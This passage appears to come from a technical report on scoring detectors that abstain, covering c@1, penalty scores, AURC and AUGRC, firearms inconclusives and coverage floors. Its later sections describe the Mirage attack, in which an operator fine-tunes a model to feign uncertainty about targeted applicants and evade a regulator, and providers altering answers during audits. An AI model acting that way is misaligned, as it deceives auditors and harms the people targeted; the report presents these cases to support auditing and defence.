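The latest edition, PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026), still allows abstention and encourages entrants to submit 0.5 "rather than making a wrong prediction". It also requires programs to judge each text in isolation, so they can no longer adjust their midpoint to the other test texts. A continuous score like the one *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes will almost never equal 0.5 by chance, so entrants have to build abstention in deliberately.

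PAN's sample output for 2026, from a simple baseline detector run on 3,589 texts, shows how a standard report can hide abstentions. Its table of right and wrong verdicts has no cell for abstentions and implies an accuracy of 97.4%, but the c@1 is 98.4%. The two scores would be equal if the detector had decided every text. The published figures are consistent with roughly 80 abstentions that the table counts as "machine-written". If so, more than half of the table's 66 false accusations are abstentions.

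Anyone who reuses c@1 should also check the formula. PAN describes it as giving non-answers "the average accuracy of the remaining cases". Taken literally, that would give detector A 95%, the result Peñas and Rodrigo designed c@1 to avoid. Their formula calculates the credit for each non-answer by dividing the number of right answers by the number of all cases, including the unanswered ones.

### Penalties for wrong answers

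Most tests of language models have the opposite fault to a brochure that prints only decisive accuracy. They give no points for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such tests teach models to bluff. They propose telling the model a confidence target t before each question and scoring it as follows:

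right answer: 1 point

abstention: 0 points

wrong answer: −t/(1 − t) points

If a model has a chance p of being right, answering earns it p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average. This is positive only when p is above t, so a model scores best by answering when its confidence exceeds the target t and abstaining otherwise. The table shows the total points for detectors A and B over the 200 pairs under this scoring rule.

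| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong pick | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 36 | 126 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 32 | 72 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 20 | −90 |

A scores higher than B when the penalty exceeds 4.6, which corresponds to a target of about 0.82. But the comparison is unfair to a detector that was not given the target. With a stricter threshold, B might also have scored well at a target of 0.90.

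A penalty score is the earlier cost rule in another form. If a referral costs 1 and a false accusation costs 20, then compared with a referral, a right verdict saves 1 and a false accusation loses 19. A penalty of 19 corresponds to a target of 0.95, which was the threshold for flagging an essay. A miss costs 5, so its penalty is 4 and the target for clearing an essay is 0.80. An evaluator can use a different penalty for each kind of error. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, the detector gave 740 right verdicts, 5 false accusations and 5 misses, so it scores 740 − 95 − 20 = 625, which is the amount it saves compared with referring every item.

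An evaluator who sets the penalty after seeing the results can choose whether A or B scores better, since a penalty of 3 favours B and one of 9 favours A. The evaluator should therefore base the penalty on the consequences of errors and abstentions in the intended use, and publish it before the test.

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects that penalties ignore how a model spreads its uncertainty. Two models can give the same reply even though one puts most of its remaining probability on a wrong answer and the other puts it on "I don't know". Burns proposes a score that reflects this difference. The objection matters to developers who can inspect a model's probabilities, but a buyer who receives only verdicts cannot apply the score.

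### Scores that cover every threshold

The scores so far describe a detector at one threshold. To compare ways of measuring confidence across all thresholds, researchers usually use AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. AURC is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower values are better.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC gives too much weight to a few confident mistakes. If the detector's most confident verdict is wrong, the selective risk starts at 100% and falls only slowly as coverage grows. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, give the exact weight of an error as −ln(1 − G), where G is the fraction of items with lower confidence. On a test of 1,000 items, an error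 in the most confident verdict counts about 11 times as much as one in the middle of the confidence ranking.

Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalised risk, which divides the errors by all the items instead of only the decided ones:

generalised risk = wrong verdicts / all items

Detector A's generalised risk is 2 in 200, or 1%, and B's is 27 in 200, or 13.5%. At a single threshold, this measure is easy to game, because it falls towards zero as a detector abstains more. Averaging it over every level of coverage, from none to all, fixes this. The average, called AUGRC, does not depend on the threshold the builder chose, so abstaining more often cannot improve it.

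AUGRC has a formula in terms of the accuracy a when the detector decides everything and the ranking quality q, which is the probability that a random right verdict has higher confidence than a random wrong one:

AUGRC = (1 − q) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

If the detector ranks its verdicts perfectly, only the second term remains. For the ten essays used earlier, a is 0.7 and q is 17/21, so AUGRC is 0.085. It would be 0.045 with perfect ranking and 0.15 with random ranking.

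The two areas can rank two detectors differently. For example, two detectors each judge ten items, numbered from the most confident judgment to the least. The first is wrong on items 1 and 10, and the second on items 4, 5 and 6.

| | Wrong on 1 and 10 | Wrong on 4, 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all ten | 80% | 70% |
| Ranking quality q | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.303 | 0.259 |
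| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.100 | 0.165 |

The first detector makes fewer mistakes and ranks them better, yet the second has the better AURC. Traub and colleagues found the same reversal with real photographs from CIFAR-10, where the method with lower accuracy and worse ranking had the better AURC because the other method made a few very confident errors. Many of the most confident errors were on ambiguous or mislabelled images, so a few bad labels can determine which method gets the better AURC.

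When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence methods on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of them. Both rankings were fairly stable when they resampled the test images, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The comparison shows that the choice of score matters, but the case for AUGRC depends on the argument about weights. A buyer for whom one confident error would be a disaster might prefer a score that penalizes such errors heavily.

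To compute either area, an evaluator needs a confidence value for every item and the verdict the detector would have given if forced to decide. Many commercial detectors don't release these. Turnitin, for example, replaces low scores with an asterisk. Unreadable files have no confidence value at all, so the evaluator has to report failures separately. Both areas also average over levels of coverage that nobody would use, although Traub and colleagues suggest restricting AUGRC to a relevant range. Neither area depends on the threshold the builder chose, so choosing a bad one doesn't change either score.

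### Inconclusive results in firearms comparison

Forensic scientists have argued about the same choice of rule for years. Firearms examiners compare the marks on fired cartridge cases to judge whether the same gun fired them. They can report an identification (same gun), an elimination (different guns) or an inconclusive result. In 2014 Ames Laboratory, a US government laboratory, published a test in which 218 examiners compared cartridge cases of known origin.

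| True origin | Identification | Elimination | Inconclusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 1,075 | 4 | 11 | 1,090 |
| Different guns | 22 | 1,421 | 735 | 2,178 |

The false-positive rate for different guns depends almost entirely on the 735 inconclusive results:

| Rule for inconclusive results | Calculation | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 22 / 2,178 | 1.0% |
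| Leave them out | 22 / 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Count them as errors | 757 / 2,178 | 34.8% |

Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of Scientific Measurements in Forensic Science*, argue that an examiner who reports an inconclusive result makes a mistake if the marks are clear enough to support a conclusion. They also warn that examiners in a test can keep their error rates low by calling the difficult comparisons inconclusive, if the scoring never counts that as an error.

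Examiners reply that an inconclusive result makes no claim about the gun, so it cannot be a false identification. Some marks are too poor to support a conclusion. Some laboratories also forbid an elimination when both guns have the same general features, such as calibre and rifling, so their examiners may report "inconclusive" because of a rule rather than doubt.

Hofmann, Carriquiry and VanderPlas (2020), in *Treatment of Inconclusives in the AFTE Range of Conclusions*, consider how these results are used in court. In the Ames test, examiners were inconclusive on 33.7% of comparisons between different guns but only 1.0% of comparisons from the same gun. An inconclusive result was therefore evidence that the guns were different, and a court that treats it as neutral overlooks evidence that helps the defendant.

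Examiners wrongly linked a gun to a cartridge case only 22 times, so 34.8% overstates how often they make that mistake. But 1.0% is a poor estimate of their skill, because it counts their 735 abstentions as right answers. If the examiners had reached a conclusion every time, their false-positive rate would have been between 1.0% and 34.8%.

A court usually needs a different figure, the share of identifications that are wrong. In this test it was 22 of 1,097, or 2.0%. This figure leaves out inconclusive results, but it depends on the mix of cases, and the test had two comparisons between different guns for each one from the same gun. A defendant who hopes for an elimination needs to know how often examiners give one when the guns are different, which was 65% of the time.

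### Unreadable scans and the 3×2 table

Medical researchers usually report a diagnostic test in a 2×2 table, with positive and negative results in the rows and patients with and without the disease in the columns. The table has no place for scans that nobody could read, so researchers often leave them out. Schuetz and colleagues (2012, *BMJ*) recommend a 3×2 table with a third row for results that doctors could not evaluate.

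They also recommend an "intention to diagnose" rule for calculating accuracy. The name comes from drug trials, in which researchers analyse every patient they intended to treat, including those who dropped out. Under the rule, an unreadable scan counts as a false negative if the patient has the disease and as a false positive if the patient doesn't. Schuetz and colleagues applied the rule to 26 studies of CT scans of the heart's arteries. Pooled sensitivity, the share of diseased patients that the test detects, fell from 98.2% to 92.7%.

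The main objection is that this is a worst case that no clinic could produce. The earlier example of 1,000 items shows why:

| | Positive | Negative | Abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 45 | 5 | 50 | 100 |
| Other items | 5 | 695 | 200 | 900 |

Leaving out the abstentions gives a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity (the share of other items that the detector clears) of 99.3%. The intention-to-diagnose rule gives 45% and 77.2%. But no system can have both of these lower figures, because the 45% applies only if the system is fail-open and the 77.2% only if it is fail-closed.

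In practice, doctors usually repeat an unreadable scan or order another test. The rule is still useful as a lower bound, especially when a manufacturer has dropped unreadable results without reporting how many. The 3×2 table is the more valuable recommendation because readers can use it to calculate the result of whichever policy they follow.

### Matching the score to the use

The best score depends on who will use it and what happens after an abstention.

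| Use | Suitable score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding how far to trust a verdict | Selective risk for that kind of verdict | A detector can improve it by deciding very little |
| Choosing a detector when the costs are known | Penalty score with costs fixed in advance | The result depends on the chosen costs |
| Running a system in which nobody follows up abstentions | Error rates under the actual fail-open or fail-closed rule | They don't apply to systems with another rule |
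| Ranking strong detectors in a contest | c@1, separately for each level of difficulty | Weak detectors gain by guessing |
| Developing better confidence signals | AUGRC | It needs scores for every item and ignores the chosen threshold |
| Checking a seller's claims | Abstentions counted as errors | It is a worst case and rewards guessing |

None of these scores can replace coverage and selective risk together. On matched pairs, let C be decisive-pair coverage, A decisive accuracy and k the penalty for a wrong pick. Then the single-threshold scores all follow from C and A:

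undecided pairs as wrong: C × A

undecided pairs as half right: ½ + C × (A − ½)

c@1: C × A × (2 − C)

penalty score per pair: C × (A − k × (1 − A))

A reader who has C and A can calculate any of these scores, and can choose k to suit the harm that errors would do. A reader who has only one of the scores can't work out C and A from it. For example, Detector A scores 59% when undecided pairs count as half right, but so does a detector that decides all 200 pairs and gets 118 right. Detector A picks the wrong member of a pair only twice, while the other detector does so 82 times.

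## Reporting abstention and watching it in use

A report on an abstaining detector should publish the raw counts and explain how the evaluator obtained them.

### A completed report

The report below is for an invented essay detector that a university is considering buying. The university paired each student's essay with a machine-written essay for the same assignment, and counted a pair as decisive if the detector gave the two essays different verdicts.

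| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Test set, fixed before the run | 300 pairs (600 essays) |
| How the university confirmed authorship | Students wrote under supervision |
| Pairs excluded before the run | 20 of 320: 12 with doubtful authorship, 8 with an essay under 300 words |
| Pairs excluded after the run | None |
| Failure abstentions | 12 (2%): 6 human, 6 machine |
| Uncertainty abstentions | 153 (25.5%): 69 human, 84 machine |
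| Coverage | 72.5%: human 75%, machine 70% |
| Coverage by length | Over 600 words 81.5%, shorter 54.5% |
| Coverage with the extra abstention rules off | 75% |
| Selective risk | 27 of 435 (6.2%): 3 false accusations, 24 misses |
| Decisive-pair coverage | 157 of 300 (52.3%, 95% interval 46.5–58.1) |
| Decisive accuracy | 156 of 157 (99.4%, 95% interval 96.5–100) |
| Undecided pairs | 126 with a missing verdict, 17 with the same verdict twice |
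| Default action | Uncertain: a teacher reviews the essay. Failed: staff ask for a new file. No accusation in either case |
| Precision of a flag if 10% of essays are machine-written | 87% |
| Essays that need staff time at that rate | 32.6% |

Several of these entries come from the malware study by Chudasama and colleagues, which ends with a list of seven things to report. The seventh item covers the share of cases sent to review, decisive coverage, the effect of switching off the abstention rules, and precision at a realistic base rate.

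Precision is the share of flags that are right, and it depends on how common the target is. Let p be the share of items that are targets, R the share of all targets that the detector flags, and F the share of all other items that it flags:

precision = p × R / (p × R + (1 − p) × F)

The university's detector flagged 186 of the 300 machine-written essays (62%) and 3 of the 300 human ones (1%). In the test, where half of the essays were machine-written, 98% of its flags were right. This precision would fall to 87% if 10% of essays were machine-written, and to 39% if only 1% were. The 87% is uncertain, because 3 false positives in 300 human essays are compatible with an underlying false positive rate of up to 2.9%, which would cut precision to 70%.

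The drop can be much larger for a weak detector. One classifier that Chudasama and colleagues tested gave verdicts on 41 memory snapshots. It flagged 11 of the 25 labelled infected and 5 of the 16 labelled clean, so its precision was 69%. If 1% of computers were infected, precision would be 1.4%, or about 70 false alarms for each real detection.

The report includes a line on authorship because the seventh item can look excellent even when the labels are misleading. For example, the projected precision at a 1% infection rate was 98% on CIC-MalMem-2022, the dataset with the shortcut described earlier.

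### Exclusions made before the test

The coverage figure leaves out cases that an evaluator removes before the run. If the university had kept all 20 excluded pairs and the detector had decided none of them, decisive-pair coverage would have been 157 out of 320, or 49.1%. If students submit short essays, the eight pairs with a short essay should have stayed in, since each would lead to an abstention in use.

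*Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) is unusually frank about such exclusions. Its system uses a language model to read several sources about a closed case and choose the reasons for the outcome from a fixed list. It abstains if the evidence for every reason is too weak. The study began with 1,000 labelled cases, of which 991 had sources attached and 162 passed an eligibility filter. It used 129 of these for fitting and the other 33 for evaluation.

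The filter removed every case whose correct label was "not determinable". Those are the cases in which abstaining is right, so the remaining 33 could not show what abstention achieves. Wu therefore makes no quantitative claim about the abstention mechanism and publishes no risk-coverage curve. Wu says a full evaluation should use the unfiltered cases and treat an abstention as a prediction of "not determinable".

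A report can make such exclusions visible by listing how many cases remained after each step and why the others left.

### Setting a coverage floor

A coverage floor is the lowest coverage a buyer will accept. For single items, the buyer can base it on the time available for review.

Suppose the university receives 1,000 essays a week, 10% of them machine-written. At the tested rates, the detector would abstain on 225 human essays and 30 machine-written ones, and flag 71 essays in total. Staff have to handle all 326, because a flag alone doesn't justify an accusation. At 20 minutes each, that takes about 109 hours a week.

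If staff have 110 hours, they can handle 330 essays. After the 71 flags, they have time for 259 abstentions, so the coverage floor is 74.1%. Expected coverage is 74.5%, which leaves room for only four more abstentions a week.

The minimum acceptable decisive-pair coverage depends on how often the detector must tell a target from a similar harmless item. If the university wants the detector to pick correctly in at least half of all pairs, coverage has to be at least 50%, because the detector can only be right on pairs where it makes a pick.

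The observed 52.3% is above 50%, but 300 pairs might give that result by chance even if the true coverage were lower. To show that a detector meets a floor c₀ with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs k decisive pairs out of N such that

Σ (from j = k to N) C(N, j) · c₀ʲ · (1 − c₀)ᴺ⁻ʲ ≤ 0.05

The left-hand side is the probability of at least k decisive pairs if true coverage is exactly at the floor. For k = 157, N = 300 and c₀ = 0.5, it is about 23%, so the test does not show that the detector meets the floor. The exact lower bound, BETA.INV(0.05, 157, 144), is 47.4%, which is below the 50% floor. The detector would have needed at least 165 decisive pairs to pass.

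A floor needs only a lower limit, so this bound puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, which makes it slightly higher than the 46.5% in the report.

The number of pairs required depends mostly on how far true coverage is above the floor. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates sample sizes for error rates. An evaluator needs 179 decided items for an 80% chance of showing that a system's error rate is below 10% when it is really 5%. The same calculation applies to coverage if undecided pairs are counted in place of errors, so 179 pairs also give an 80% chance of showing that coverage is above 90% when it is really 95%.

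| Floor | True coverage | Pairs needed for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 28 |
| 50% | 60% | about 160 |
| 50% | 52.3% | about 2,900 |
| 90% | 95% | 179 |

Setting a separate floor for each group takes more data, because the evaluator has to divide the permitted 5% risk among the groups. Priye and colleagues find that with 50 groups, the requirement rises from 179 to 450 items per group, and to 13,407 if the true error rate is 9% instead of 5%. A university that wants a floor for every department may therefore have to combine small departments, and should decide which ones to combine before it sees the test results.

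### Meeting a floor without a better detector

A seller can raise coverage by replacing abstentions with random verdicts. The invented detector abstained on 165 essays. Deciding each of these by coin toss would make about 63 more pairs decisive and raise coverage from 52% to 73%. Decisive accuracy would fall only to about 93%, because most of the new decisive pairs would still include one genuine verdict.

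The coin tosses would also flag about half of the 75 human-written essays on which the detector had abstained, raising false accusations from 3 to about 40 among the 300 students. A buyer who sets a coverage floor therefore also needs a limit on false accusations, with both measured on the same items.

A seller can also pass by adding easy cases. The detector decided 124 of the 200 pairs of longer essays (62%) but only 33 of the 100 pairs of shorter ones. If the seller added another 100 long pairs and the detector decided 62 of them, the total would be 219 out of 400. That is enough to show that the detector meets a 50% floor, although the detector has not changed. The buyer can prevent this by fixing the mix of cases in advance or by setting a separate floor for short essays.

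### Monitoring the abstention rate

The log for each item should contain:

- the time, the detector's version and its thresholds
- the score and the output, including the cause of any abstention
- the components that worked and those that failed
- the action that followed
- the reviewer's finding and the time the review took

In the malware system, each snapshot also gets three health flags, which record whether data extraction, graph building and analysis finished. Chudasama and colleagues warn that these flags show only that a program produced readable output, so a forensic tool that silently misses injected code still passes.

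Staff should track failure and uncertainty abstentions separately. The university normally has about 255 abstentions a week, and with only chance variation the total would usually fall between 228 and 282. Suppose a software fault doubles the failures from 20 to 40. The total rises to 275, which is within its usual range, but 40 is far outside the usual range for failures. These ranges assume that essays are independent, but whole classes submit at once, so real totals will vary more. A few months of records give a better idea of the normal range.

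| Possible cause | What the log may show | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of input | More uncertainty abstentions in one course or file type | Label a sample of the new items |
| A broken component | A sudden rise in failures from the same component | Run the fault tests |
| A new version or threshold | A change on the release date | Run both versions on the same items |
| People provoking abstentions | Repeated attempts from a few accounts, with small edits | Compare the successive submissions |

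Running a fixed set of old items every week helps to separate these causes. If the abstention rate changes on the old items, the detector has changed. If it changes only on new submissions, the inputs or the programs that prepare them are more likely to be responsible. Both can change at once. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a change in the data does not by itself show whether the population has changed or the data have become corrupted, and that performance estimates can be wrong if they allow for only one of these.

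Small changes in training can greatly change how often a model abstains. When Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with a score of −1 for both abstentions and wrong answers, the models answered almost everything. Raising the score for abstentions to −0.9 made coverage drop abruptly. Builders should therefore measure a detector's coverage again whenever they retrain it, even after a minor adjustment.

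A falling abstention rate also needs an explanation. A new exception handler may be turning failures into verdicts, or a detector that adds up votes may have gained more sources. Wu analyses a rule that gives an answer once enough sources support it, however many were consulted. Suppose 20% of items are targets, and each source reports 90% of targets and wrongly reports 20% of other items. If two of three sources report an item, the probability that it is a target is 39%. If two of six do, the probability is about 0.1%, because four sources examined the item and reported nothing. The rule treats both cases alike, so connecting more sources produces more answers on weaker evidence. This calculation assumes that the sources err independently and that a source's not reporting an item is evidence that it is not a target.

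A rise in the abstention rate can quickly overload staff. If the university's abstentions rose from 255 to 300 a week, staff would have 371 essays to handle each week but time for only 330. The backlog would grow by 41 essays a week and reach 410 after a ten-week term. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the detector's verdicts, because the abstention rate does not measure how many verdicts are wrong.

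### Operators who create uncertainty on purpose

The operator of a detector may also cause abstentions deliberately. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly refusing them. The lender makes its model "uncertain" about them, so a regulator sees fewer refusals, and sends them into a slow, demanding review in the hope that they give up.

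They built such an attack, called Mirage. The operator takes a model that works normally and trains it further. For most people, the training rewards right answers as usual. For the targeted people, it pushes the model towards nearly equal probabilities for all classes, with slightly more for the right one. With C classes and a setting ε between 0 and 1, the probabilities it aims for are:

right class: ε + (1 − ε)/C

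each other class: (1 − ε)/C

A loan will either be repaid or not, so there are two classes and C is 2. With ε at 0.2, the model's target is 0.60 for the right class and 0.40 for the other. If the lender requires a confidence of 0.80, the model abstains on these applicants. An audit of accuracy doesn't detect the problem because the model still favours the right answer.

The proposed defence looks for people about whom the model is right much more often than its confidence implies. The auditor supplies a reference set of cases with known outcomes, and the check works as follows:

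1. The operator commits cryptographically to one model, so it cannot swap in another during the audit.
2. The operator runs the model on every reference case and proves that the confidence values came from that model.
3. The protocol sorts the cases into bins by confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers.
4. The model passes if the gap in every bin is below a limit that the auditor has set.

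The proofs are zero-knowledge, so the operator can show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The auditor learns whether the model passed, but nothing about its internal parameters.

Rabanser and colleagues tried the attack on several datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

| Task and targeted group | Share targeted | Accuracy, before and after | Calibration error, before and after | Gap in the affected bin |
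|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment: under 35, low credit score, home-improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.11 |
| Income: married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.09 |
| Age from a photograph: white men | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.33 |
| Objects in photographs: willow trees | 1.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.58 |

Accuracy barely moved, while calibration error at least doubled. An operator can make the attack harder to detect by lowering confidence less, but this also makes the targeted people harder to separate from everyone else. Removing the small advantage for the correct class also fails to hide the attack, because on the loan data it cut accuracy for the targeted applicants from 94% to 51%, which an ordinary audit would notice.

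The limit is hard to choose. Rabanser and colleagues suggest 0.01 to 0.03 as an example limit on average calibration error. At 0.03, the tampered loan and income models would both pass, while both untampered image models would fail. Checking each bin separately helps because the tampering affects only a few bins, but small bins are noisy. In a bin of 20 cases with an average confidence of 0.60, chance alone often produces a calibration gap of 0.11, as large as in the loan experiment.

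The reference set must also include enough of the targeted people. When the researchers removed those people from it, the attack became much harder to detect. This is a serious obstacle in lending, because a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it is least likely to have outcomes for the people it turned away.

The proofs took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model, or about an hour for the 9,000 reference cases. For the model that guessed ages from photographs, they took an estimated 333 seconds per case, or 18 days for its 4,741 cases.

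A failed check does not prove intent, because a model can be badly calibrated by accident. A pass covers only the model the operator committed to, so the auditor also has to confirm that the same model handles customers' cases. Without such safeguards, an operator can change its answers during an audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows this for audits that compare how often different groups receive favourable decisions, and proposes a protocol that stops the operator from tailoring its changes to the auditor's questions.

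An auditor who cannot arrange a cryptographic proof can start with the logs. If one group's cases go to review unusually often, and reviewers then nearly always confirm the answer the model had scored highest, the auditor should investigate the model's stated uncertainty about that group.
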